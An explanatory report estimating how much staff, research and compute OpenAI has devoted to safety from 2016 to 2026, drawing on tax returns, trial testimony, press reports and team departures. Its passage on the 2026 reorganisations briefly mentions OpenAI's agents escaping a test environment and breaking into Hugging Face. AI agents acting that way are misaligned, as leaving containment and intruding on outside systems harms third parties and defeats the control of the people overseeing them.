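# Measuring OpenAI's safety investment through headcount, publications and compute

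## What counts as safety investment and how a share is calculated

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with $1 billion pledged by donors. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work without needing to make a financial return and to encourage its researchers to publish, and warned that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". An early version of OpenAI's *Mission* page, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, gave the goal as building "safe AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research. ChatGPT, released in November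 2022, turned the laboratory into a mass-market business. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission as well as earn money for its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns 26% of it. *Built to benefit everyone*, by board chair Taylor (2025), gave the mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity".

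OpenAI has never published a regular account of how many people, papers or chips it devotes to safety. The most obvious use for such an account would be to check the company's claims about its priorities. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, SecurityWeek reported that he and Altman had both said they wanted the company to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Staffing and spending are easier to check, at least in principle, than what the two men intended in 2015. Staffing also reflects a trade-off, because the company could have assigned each safety researcher to its products instead.

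The safety share also bears on the larger question of whether OpenAI's existence has lowered or raised the risk from AI. The founders argued that, since nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, the world needed a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome ahead of its own interest. Critics answer that another rich laboratory at the frontier makes everyone develop AI faster. The founders' argument is stronger if OpenAI also did a good deal of safety work, so a share of 30% would support it and a share of 1% would weaken it. Neither figure would settle the question, because some of OpenAI's safety researchers would presumably have done similar work at a university or a rival, and someone would still have to estimate how much OpenAI sped up AI development.

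Some people want to measure the share of resources spent on safety because they have a target for it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a legal minimum share of compute for safety research (compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, study and run AI models). In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the control of superintelligent AI. Once a share becomes a promise or a rule, the definition of safety matters a great deal, because the easiest way to comply is to relabel existing work.

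### Two disputed quantities

The safety share is the amount of a company's staff, publications or compute devoted to safety, divided by the total. People disagree equally about what to count as safety and what to include in the total.

The broad definition of safety covers all work that makes AI systems less harmful, including content moderation, safeguards against misuse, evaluations and policy. The narrow definition, often called AGI safety, covers only work on keeping future, highly capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, two philosophers, find no consensus among researchers on where the field's edge lies. Many researchers, they argue, would accept the broad definition if someone put it to them, and then write and organise as though the narrow one were true, treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as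 marginal. (Alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is a smaller category than safety on the broad definition, though some writers use the words interchangeably.)

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad definition. It explains what the field's various projects have in common, and they expect it to reduce more harm because funders and governments would then judge each project on its merits. That is a reasonable way to decide who belongs in a field, but it works less well for auditing a company. A consumer business with hundreds of millions of users has to pay for moderation whatever its founders believed about AGI, so a single broad figure would not show whether it also works hard on controlling future systems. But the narrow definition requires guessing which of today's projects will still matter for systems that nobody has built.

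The broad definition also depends on a project's purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm, and they allow one project to belong to several fields. An accountant, however, has to assign each person to one category or divide their hours among several, and the person's manager usually decides which.

The denominator is also hard to define. For headcount, it can be all employees or only researchers. OpenAI has hired many people in sales, support and product design since 2022, so a safety team of constant size would shrink quickly as a share of all staff and more slowly as a share of research staff. A critic and a defender of the company could therefore cite different shares, both of them accurate.

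A hypothetical company illustrates how much these choices matter. It employs 1,000 people, including 400 researchers. Sixty people work on safety broadly defined, and 15 of them work on AGI safety.

| | Divided by all 1,000 staff | Divided by 400 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition (60 people) | 6% | 15% |
| Narrow definition (15 people) | 1.5% | 3.75% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and nobody has miscounted. The 15% also rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that all 60 safety staff are researchers. If half of them are policy specialists and abuse investigators, only 30 belong in a count of researchers, and the share falls to 7.5%. (The 3.75% makes the same assumption about the 15, where it is more plausible.)

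The same difficulty is worse for compute, because customers use so much of it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a laboratory might pay for safety work, starting from an assumed split of 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety then gets 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute. These proportions also change quickly. According to estimates that Gan cites, research and development accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a laboratory with those proportions had held safety at 10% of research compute, safety's share of total compute would have fallen from 7.5% to 5% in a year, only because customers used a larger share.

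### Four borderline cases

Training from human feedback is probably the hardest activity to classify. People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated well. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. They see "no clear boundary" between safety research and capabilities research. The broad definition includes all training from human feedback, which at a company like OpenAI could mean counting much of the staff who prepare a model for release. The narrow definition includes only work on future systems too capable for people to judge unaided, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. The choice of definition changes totals a great deal. Of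 the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from three companies, 31 concerned better ways of using human feedback, though many of those dealt with future systems and so fit the narrow definition too.

Cybersecurity covers several jobs. Some staff try to stop outsiders from stealing a model, some try to stop customers from using it to break into other people's computers, and some protect the payroll system. Both definitions exclude payroll security. The broad one includes the other two jobs, while the narrow one includes them only when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, such as the theft of a model able to cripple a power grid. Even specialists who care mostly about large-scale risks disagree about what to count. Delaney and colleagues exclude protection against model theft from their category of "safe AI development", though they call it potentially valuable. Bengio and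 colleagues include defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks in the work they say should receive a third of the budget.

The two definitions differ most clearly on child safety and content moderation. Filters that catch sexual material involving minors and staff who investigate abusive accounts count as safety under the broad definition because they reduce harm from AI systems, but not under the narrow one, because they do almost nothing to keep a future superhuman system under control. These teams grow with the number of users, so the safety share under the broad definition can rise after a product succeeds, even if the research hasn't changed.

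Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Both definitions include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and so do Delaney and colleagues, who found nine such papers among their 80. Only the broad definition includes tests for hateful output. Neither should include ordinary benchmarks, which companies run to find out whether a new model is better than the last, but these are hard to distinguish from safety tests. Bengio and colleagues want evaluators to measure general abilities such as long-term planning as well as specific dangers like hacking, and a good test of long-term planning is just as useful to the team trying to improve that ability.

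For OpenAI, most of the total depends on how these cases are counted. In sworn testimony in May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, described the groups included in a figure of about 200 safety staff. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists teams for guardrails and evaluations, catastrophic risks, alignment, writing the rules of model behaviour, and investigations. This is a broad numerator, and a narrow definition would include only some of those 200 people.

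### Inputs, outputs and results

Outsiders can count the inputs to safety work (people, chips and money) and its outputs (papers, tests and monitoring tools). The intended result is a system less likely to do harm, but no one has a direct measure of that for the most serious risks, because those catastrophes have not happened.

Safety inputs only loosely predict results. In Gan's model, half of what a laboratory learns about safety comes without any dedicated compute, for instance from watching its released models, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan chose these numbers rather than estimating them from data, but some form of diminishing returns seems likely. Safety work can also speed up capability research, in which case part of the investment undermines safety. Managers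 can also release a model despite the risks that an excellent evaluation has identified.

A low share can also mislead. An engineer on the main training run who removes weapons instructions from the data has made the model safer, but may not be counted as safety staff. Holding back a finished model may be among the most expensive things a company can do for safety, yet it adds nothing to the safety share of staff, papers or compute. Gan notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, has told investors that it held back releases so that its safety measures could keep pace. The share is also a better guide to priorities than to progress, because progress depends partly on absolute size. A 100-person company with a 20% share has 20 people on safety, while a 4,000-person company with a 5% share has 200, and for some research problems the 200 will get further.

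### Where the numbers come from

Sworn testimony carries more weight than interviews because lying under oath is punishable, but it tends to give a round number in answer to a lawyer's question and to use the company's own definition of which teams count. Leaks and former employees' accounts can reveal what a company would rather keep private, especially decisions about compute, but the people who talk have often left unhappy and may have seen only their own part of the company. Outside researchers can apply one definition to several companies by counting staff from professional profiles, team pages and author lists. These counts miss anyone without a public profile and depend on job titles that can mean little.

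Publication records are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, since each paper has a date, a title and authors, but they cover only what a company chooses to release. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may hold back safety research for commercial or security reasons, or to avoid the effort of writing it up. Companies have even stronger commercial reasons to keep capability research secret. Leaving out that research makes the research total too small and the safety share too high.

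Company documents range from blog posts to filings with securities regulators, where false statements bring legal liability. Even formal filings may lack the necessary figures. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan reports that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week, and the company says it plans its compute in total, without assigning it to individual workloads. From Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Gan calculated that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's registration statement was still confidential in June 2026, when CBS News reported on it in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*, so outsiders could not make the same calculation for OpenAI.

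## Counts of OpenAI's safety staff, 2016 to 2026

The best figure for OpenAI's safety staff is about 200, from sworn testimony in May 2026. Counts for earlier years are scattered, cover different teams and use different definitions, and some years have no count at all. Total staff is easier to track, although those figures have a gap between 2019 and 2021.

### The nonprofit's tax returns

OpenAI reported 113 employees for 2018 on Form 990, the public tax return that American nonprofits file each year, according to the data in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. That is probably more people than worked there on any one day, because employers take the number from the wage statements they filed for the whole calendar year, including those for summer interns and people who left in January.

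People who were there remember a smaller organisation. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had about 50 people when he joined in 2017. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported that 50 or 60 people attended the February 2018 staff meeting where Musk explained why he was leaving. Both numbers are compatible with the tax return, because if OpenAI grew during 2018 and took on interns, it could have paid 113 people over the year without ever having that many at once.

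The return does not list safety spending separately. OpenAI had to divide its spending among programmes, management and fundraising, and it reported $46.0 million of its $51.5 million under programmes. That total combines any spending on safety research with spending on other projects, including a robot hand and a system that played the video game Dota 2.

In 2018, OpenAI charged 21.6% of wages to management, and the same percentage of rent, travel and depreciation, so its accountants probably worked out one ratio and applied it to everything. If that ratio reflected how staff spent their time, nearly four fifths of the payroll went to research and engineering, and safety staff would have made up a similar share of all employees as of technical employees alone.

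Wages are a poor basis for estimating headcount. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the tax returns from 2016 to 2024, lists wages for each year but not staff numbers. OpenAI paid about $13.2 million in wages in 2018, or roughly $117,000 for each of its 113 employees. Dividing the 2017 wages of $14.6 million by that average gives 125 people, two and a half times the number Achiam remembered. Interns and others who worked for part of the year probably lower the 2018 average, and a few researchers earned far more than their colleagues (Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received $1.9 million in 2016).

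Job titles don't help much either. The 2019 return lists some of the best-paid staff, including Christopher Olah, who led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He and three colleagues on the list all have the title "Technical Staff". Achiam testified that his first job at OpenAI was safety research, so the company had at least one safety researcher in 2017 and presumably several. No public count of them exists for any year from 2016 to 2019.

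After 2018 the returns can't be used to count even total staff, because OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved most employees onto its payroll. The nonprofit's spending on pay and benefits fell from $15.4 million in 2018 to $0.6 million in 2019. It had 11 employees in 2020, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Sutskever received nothing from the nonprofit in 2020 and $298,372 from related organisations. By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

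These later returns can't be used to calculate the share of OpenAI's staff who worked on safety, because nearly everyone at OpenAI worked for the subsidiary. At the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment group, then called the Reflection team, had seven members. Dividing seven by the 11 employees on the tax return gives a meaningless 64%. There is no good total for 2020 to use instead.

The count of seven leaves out Olah's interpretability group, the policy staff, and any engineers on other teams who spent part of their time on safety. The names come from the author list of the team's paper on training models to summarise text, which has nine authors, so an outsider who counted authors would have overestimated the team's size by two. Author lists and team pages are good evidence that particular people worked on something at a particular time, but weaker evidence of a team's size, because co-authors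 may belong elsewhere and new recruits may not have published yet.

### The research staff in 2022

The earliest breakdown of OpenAI's researchers dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. An employee sorted them loosely by the kind of work they did, and Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of the breakdown. About 100 people worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy research. Researchers made up around half of the organisation, which implies a total staff of roughly 290.

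On these numbers, alignment had 21% of the researchers and about 10% of all staff. With policy research included, the shares were 31% and about 16%. These shares are high compared with any later figures, but they are one person's estimate, and people on different teams often worked together.

The 30 alignment researchers don't fit neatly into either definition of safety, because some studied how to supervise models more capable than people and others worked on making OpenAI's current models follow instructions. The breakdown also omits staff outside research, such as the trust and safety team that dealt with abuse, so a count using the broad definition would have exceeded 45 by an unknown amount.

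Sutskever is hard to include in a headcount because in 2022 he had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. A headcount has to include him as one person or leave him out, whereas a count in full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person working full time) would add 0.5. OpenAI has never published its safety staffing in FTEs, though an FTE count would probably be more informative than a headcount because its senior researchers move between projects.

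### Total staff since ChatGPT

OpenAI had 375 employees in January 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects figures from other sources. The site attributes this number to the nonprofit, which can't be right given the tax returns, but it is plausible for the whole company because it falls between the roughly 290 employees of mid-2022 and the approximately 770 that newspapers reported in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Press reports put the total above 3,000 in November 2025.

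OpenAI's total workforce was about 4,500 by March 2026. Tetley (2026), summarising a Financial Times report for Bloomberg, wrote that the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Many outlets repeated both numbers, but they all trace back to two people whom the Financial Times did not name. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment, according to the Reuters text in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*.

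Press reports in July 2026 still gave a figure of roughly 4,500. Either OpenAI was hiring more slowly than planned, or reporters were reusing the March figure. The second seems at least as likely, since nobody outside the company has a better number.

Even with these doubts, the growth is large, with total staff rising about twelvefold between January 2023 and March 2026. To keep 10% of its staff on alignment, as in 2022, OpenAI would have needed about 450 alignment researchers by then.

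### Online profiles

Companies that sell workforce data give quite different totals. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 for June 2026, more than twice the press figure. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) gives 464 for December 2025, although OpenAI OpCo is the legal name of OpenAI's operating company and should employ a large part of the staff.

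Such services rely heavily on professional profiles that people write themselves. Software collects the profiles, matches each employer's name to a legal entity, and may then adjust the total for people who have no profile. Any of these steps can introduce errors. A contractor who rates chatbot answers may list OpenAI as an employer, and so may someone who only builds products with its tools. Former employees also forget to update their profiles.

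Revelio's matching of names to entities probably produced the odd split between its two figures. Most people type "OpenAI" rather than a subsidiary's name, and the software seems to have assigned nearly all of them to the foundation, a nonprofit that had one employee in 2024. Revelio also classes the foundation as a financial services company.

Other details suggest that the profiles include many people who are not OpenAI employees, or that the estimates built on them are poor. Revelio puts the average salary at OpenAI OpCo in 2025 at $75,500, well below the roughly $117,000 per employee that the nonprofit paid in 2018, even with interns in the average. Revelio also estimates that OpenAI OpCo shrank by 14.7% between 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was hiring quickly.

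Revelio's count is too high by a factor that varies, so it doesn't show how fast the company grew either. Its figures for the foundation rise about 3.6 times, from 2,811 in 2023 to 10,021 in 2026, while the press figures rise 5.8 times between November 2023 and March 2026.

Profiles are even less suited to counting safety staff. A search for "safety" or "alignment" would miss safety staff with general titles like Olah's and include moderators at outside firms. With enough time, a researcher could take names from the profiles, check each person's papers and posts, and arrive at a credible minimum count.

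### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter testified for the defence in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches AI safety, joined the company's board in August 2024. Lopatto and Field reported the figure from the trial, as did the local television station KTVU in *Live updates*, so a reporting error is unlikely.

According to Lopatto and Field, he listed safety systems (guardrails and evaluations), preparedness (catastrophic risks), alignment, model policy (rules for how models should behave) and other teams that carry out investigations.

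KTVU has the same list except for a "model team" in place of the alignment team. This is almost certainly a mishearing or a typing error, since everything else matches. But anyone relying on that report alone might conclude that OpenAI no longer had an alignment team.

Kolter gave the number under oath, which is one reason to take it seriously. He also chairs the committee that reviews the safety of OpenAI's releases, and he testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Someone in that job should know roughly how many people work on safety. But he oversees the staff without managing them, so he presumably got the number from the company.

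He also had reasons to give a high number. OpenAI called him to answer Musk's claim that it had put profit ahead of safety, and he told the jury that this had not been his experience. He was also a paid director, and received $53,494 from organisations related to the nonprofit in 2024, according to ProPublica. This doesn't suggest that he misled the court, but it does suggest that OpenAI had no motive to leave a team out. The figure of 200 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as a count of its dedicated safety staff.

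The trial did not settle whether the figure was fair. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that verdict, so neither had to decide how seriously OpenAI took safety.

The figure of 200 could still be too low as a measure of effort. Engineers outside the listed groups may spend some of their time making models safer. Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of two groups OpenAI had dissolved: the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, and the AGI readiness team. The 200 may not include any former members of those groups who now work in ordinary research teams.

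According to a summary by Mentat, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had also estimated about 200 in March 2026, in agreement with Kolter, but did not disclose the counting method. Olson quite possibly got the number from OpenAI, in which case the two estimates are not independent.

There is no 2026 figure for the narrow definition. Kolter does not break the 200 down by team in either court report, and the last public numbers come from Fortune (2024), which reported that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

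### The safety share

The table puts the usable figures in order of date. The Revelio totals are not in it because they contradict each other.

| Date | Total staff | Safety staff | Source and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 50 | no count | Achiam's testimony, from Lopatto and Field |
| 2018 | 113 over the year | no count | Tax return, from Siviq |
| End of 2020 | no usable figure | 7 | Main alignment team, without interpretability or policy |
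| Mid-2022 | about 290 | 30, or 45 with policy research | An employee's estimate; researchers only |
| January 2023 | 375 | no count | Longterm Wiki |
| November 2023 | about 770 | no count | Press reports |
| August 2024 | no figure | about 16 | Fortune; AGI safety only |
| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | no count | Press reports |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | see May 2026 | Unnamed people, from Tetley |
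| May 2026 | see March 2026 | about 200 | Kolter's testimony; broad definition |

Dividing 200 by 4,500 gives a safety share of 4.4%. Both numbers are round, so the decimal place means little. If "about 200" means 175 to 225 and "about 4,500" means 4,250 to 4,750, the share could be anywhere from 3.7% to 5.3%.

The dates don't quite match either, since the total is from March and the testimony is from May, and OpenAI was hiring in between. If it had grown at the steady pace needed to reach 8,000 people by the end of December, it would have had about 5,100 when Kolter testified, and the share would have been 3.9%.

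If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees without hiring anyone for safety, the share would drop to 2.5%. That is a lower limit for the plan, not a forecast. To hold the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, 156 more than Kolter's figure. The Financial Times reported that most of the recruits would go to product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the research posts could be in safety, so the report does not establish whether the share will rise or fall.

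Safety staff as a share of research staff is harder to estimate, because there is no public count of OpenAI's researchers for 2026. If researchers were still half of the company, as in 2022, there would be 2,250 of them, and Kolter's 200 would equal 8.9% of that number. If they were only a quarter, the share would be 17.8%. Both percentages are too high, since some of the 200 are not researchers.

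If half of the 200 worked on controlling future systems or preventing catastrophe, the share under the narrow definition would be 2.2% of all staff. If only a fifth did, it would be 0.9%. This count would most obviously include the alignment and preparedness teams, and OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing their sizes.

Alignment researchers alone made up about 10% of OpenAI's staff in 2022, while all the safety teams together made up about 4.4% in 2026. The 2026 share is less than half the 2022 share, even though it uses a broader definition of safety staff. The number of safety staff almost certainly rose over those four years, but the company's total staff grew much faster.

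Part of this decline may be a change of label. Some of the alignment researchers of 2022 trained OpenAI's models to follow instructions, and by 2026 OpenAI may have treated that work as ordinary product development and placed the people who do it outside the safety teams. The relabelling would have to be quite extensive to explain the whole decline, because even if only half of the 30 had counted as safety staff in 2022, they would have been about 5% of the company, not including anyone from policy or trust and safety.

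A much higher figure of 650 or more safety staff also circulates, which would raise the share to at least 14%. Nobody seems to have given a source for it, a date, or a list of the teams it covers. It might include cybersecurity staff, outside moderators and everyone who trains models on human feedback, but this is a guess. Kolter said 200, though he had good reason to cite the larger number if OpenAI could have defended it in court.

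## Departures and reorganisations as evidence

OpenAI has lost many of its best-known safety researchers since 2020, and it has closed three teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI. These events are often the only public evidence of how its safety staff changed between the scattered counts. They are easy to misread, because exits are only one of the things that change the size of a group:

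staff at the end of a period = staff at the start + recruits + transfers in − exits − transfers out

Journalists cover departures thoroughly, transfers occasionally, and new hires rarely. A long list of departures is therefore compatible with a safety staff that was shrinking, stable or growing.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including Olah. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, describes the founders as an early wave of departing safety staff. That is roughly right, but the founders also included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work. The number of safety staff who left depends on whether one counts people like Brown and Clark, and those who followed later.

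OpenAI's main alignment team had only seven people at the end of 2020, so losing even a few senior colleagues must have hurt. Yet the company's alignment staff almost certainly grew over the next year and a half, to about 30. Anyone who had followed only the departures would have expected it to shrink.

### The Superalignment team and Kokotajlo's estimate

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which had perhaps 25 members, in May 2024, less than a year after setting it up. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research. As far as outsiders knew that week, the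 rest of the team was staying at OpenAI under new managers.

The best evidence of what happened next comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024). That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%, most of it during 2024. The article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, is the source of the last public numbers for AGI safety staff.

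Kokotajlo did not publish a list or explain exactly who qualified. He seems to have used something close to the narrow definition, because the article separately discusses people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight people who left, including co-founder John Schulman. If Kokotajlo also counted himself, those names account for 11 of the 14, which makes the size of the loss fairly credible.

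The original 30 are harder to check. Schulman, for instance, had led much of the work on training ChatGPT with human feedback, and a stricter count might have left him out. Kokotajlo had left four months before the interview, so he presumably relied on friends still working on AGI safety at the company. He was also a public critic of OpenAI, with some reason to emphasise its losses.

OpenAI did not respond before Fortune published the article on 26 August. A day later a spokesperson told the magazine that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", but neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. OpenAI could easily have corrected a badly wrong figure, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that the estimate was about right.

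Kokotajlo's figure of 16 counts only those who remained from an existing group. It excludes any recent recruits, so it is closer to a minimum for the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and was growing, so the 16 who stayed made up at most about 2% of the company.

Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, though he said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI's publications would understate the safety work of the people who stayed.

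### AGI Readiness and Campbell's testimony

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them. According to Obsolete, other departments absorbed the team. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned at the same time after more than six years there. He, too, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, and PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes him as saying he could be "more effective externally".

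In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified to the jury about its closure as a witness for Musk. She said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there, from 2021 to 2024, and that it had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. Members could look for other jobs inside the company, but about half of her team left, according to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

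Neither that report nor the one in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, gives the size of the team, so half the team could be three people or ten. Piedmont Exedra also reports that Campbell learned of both closures at the end of 2024. This must be a mistake by her or the reporter, since OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May.

Her own case is more informative than the fraction. OpenAI was willing to keep her, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and she told the court that it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without that work. If others were in the same position, the offer of a transfer let them keep a job but not continue their research, and those who accepted may have moved to quite different work.

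During cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of compute, such as OpenAI received through its deals with Microsoft. The lawyer was presumably arguing that OpenAI needed commercial partners, and therefore products, to pursue its mission at all. Campbell agreed that commercial AI products required the compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

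She also thought that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023, though she said this was because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This is consistent with her account of the closures and makes her a more credible witness, because she was evidently not trying to make OpenAI look as bad as possible.

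### Transfers out of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team lost two leaders who stayed at the company. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another job in its research organisation, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down in spring 2025. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI.

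A list of people who left OpenAI would include neither man, although each internal move took an experienced manager out of safety. A count of departures can therefore understate the losses as well as exaggerate them. Outsiders learn of such transfers mainly when the person is senior enough to interest a journalist, so a junior evaluator's move to the team behind ChatGPT's shopping features would go unreported.

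When the newsletter Obsolete asked about Candela in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that several teams now shared the preparedness work, covering capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. By then, OpenAI had also put an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of decisions about safety rules, with Sandhini Agarwal as its leader. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or "who was working on it".

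### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026 and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite the name, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its members may never have counted as alignment researchers. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. No one left the company at that point, although Achiam resigned in July.

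OpenAI made a much larger change that same month, putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and now became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that the reorganisation was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

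Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes a statement by Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defending the merger. He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. That is a reasonable aim, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before its release can do little except ask for a delay. But Glaese is also responsible for research progress, so one person now has to weigh the two goals when they conflict. The merger itself did not add or remove staff.

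In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) summarised the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and concluded that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks.

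OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, specialists in different areas handle the work, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team.

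The disagreement hardly matters for a headcount, since neither account includes job losses, but it matters more for the quality of the work. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture, and a model that is only moderately good at both hacking and biology might worry someone who saw the two results together. In OpenAI's account, Jain is the person who sees both. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

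The changes will make later counts hard to compare with Kolter's figure of about 200, which dates from two months before the merger. OpenAI's safety staff will appear to shrink if the company begins to class biology evaluators as researchers, or to multiply if it counts everyone under a vice president of research and safety.

### The exits of October 2026

Four more safety employees left around the start of October 2026, for quite different reasons. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned after three and a half years. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. Simon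 interviewed Robinson for NPR a week later (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

OpenAI fired the other three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

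Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not given enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. In a staff count, the three dismissals and Robinson's resignation count equally, as a loss of four people, or 2% of Kolter's 200. The larger effect may be on those who stayed. The three researchers feared their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, an effect that a headcount would not measure.

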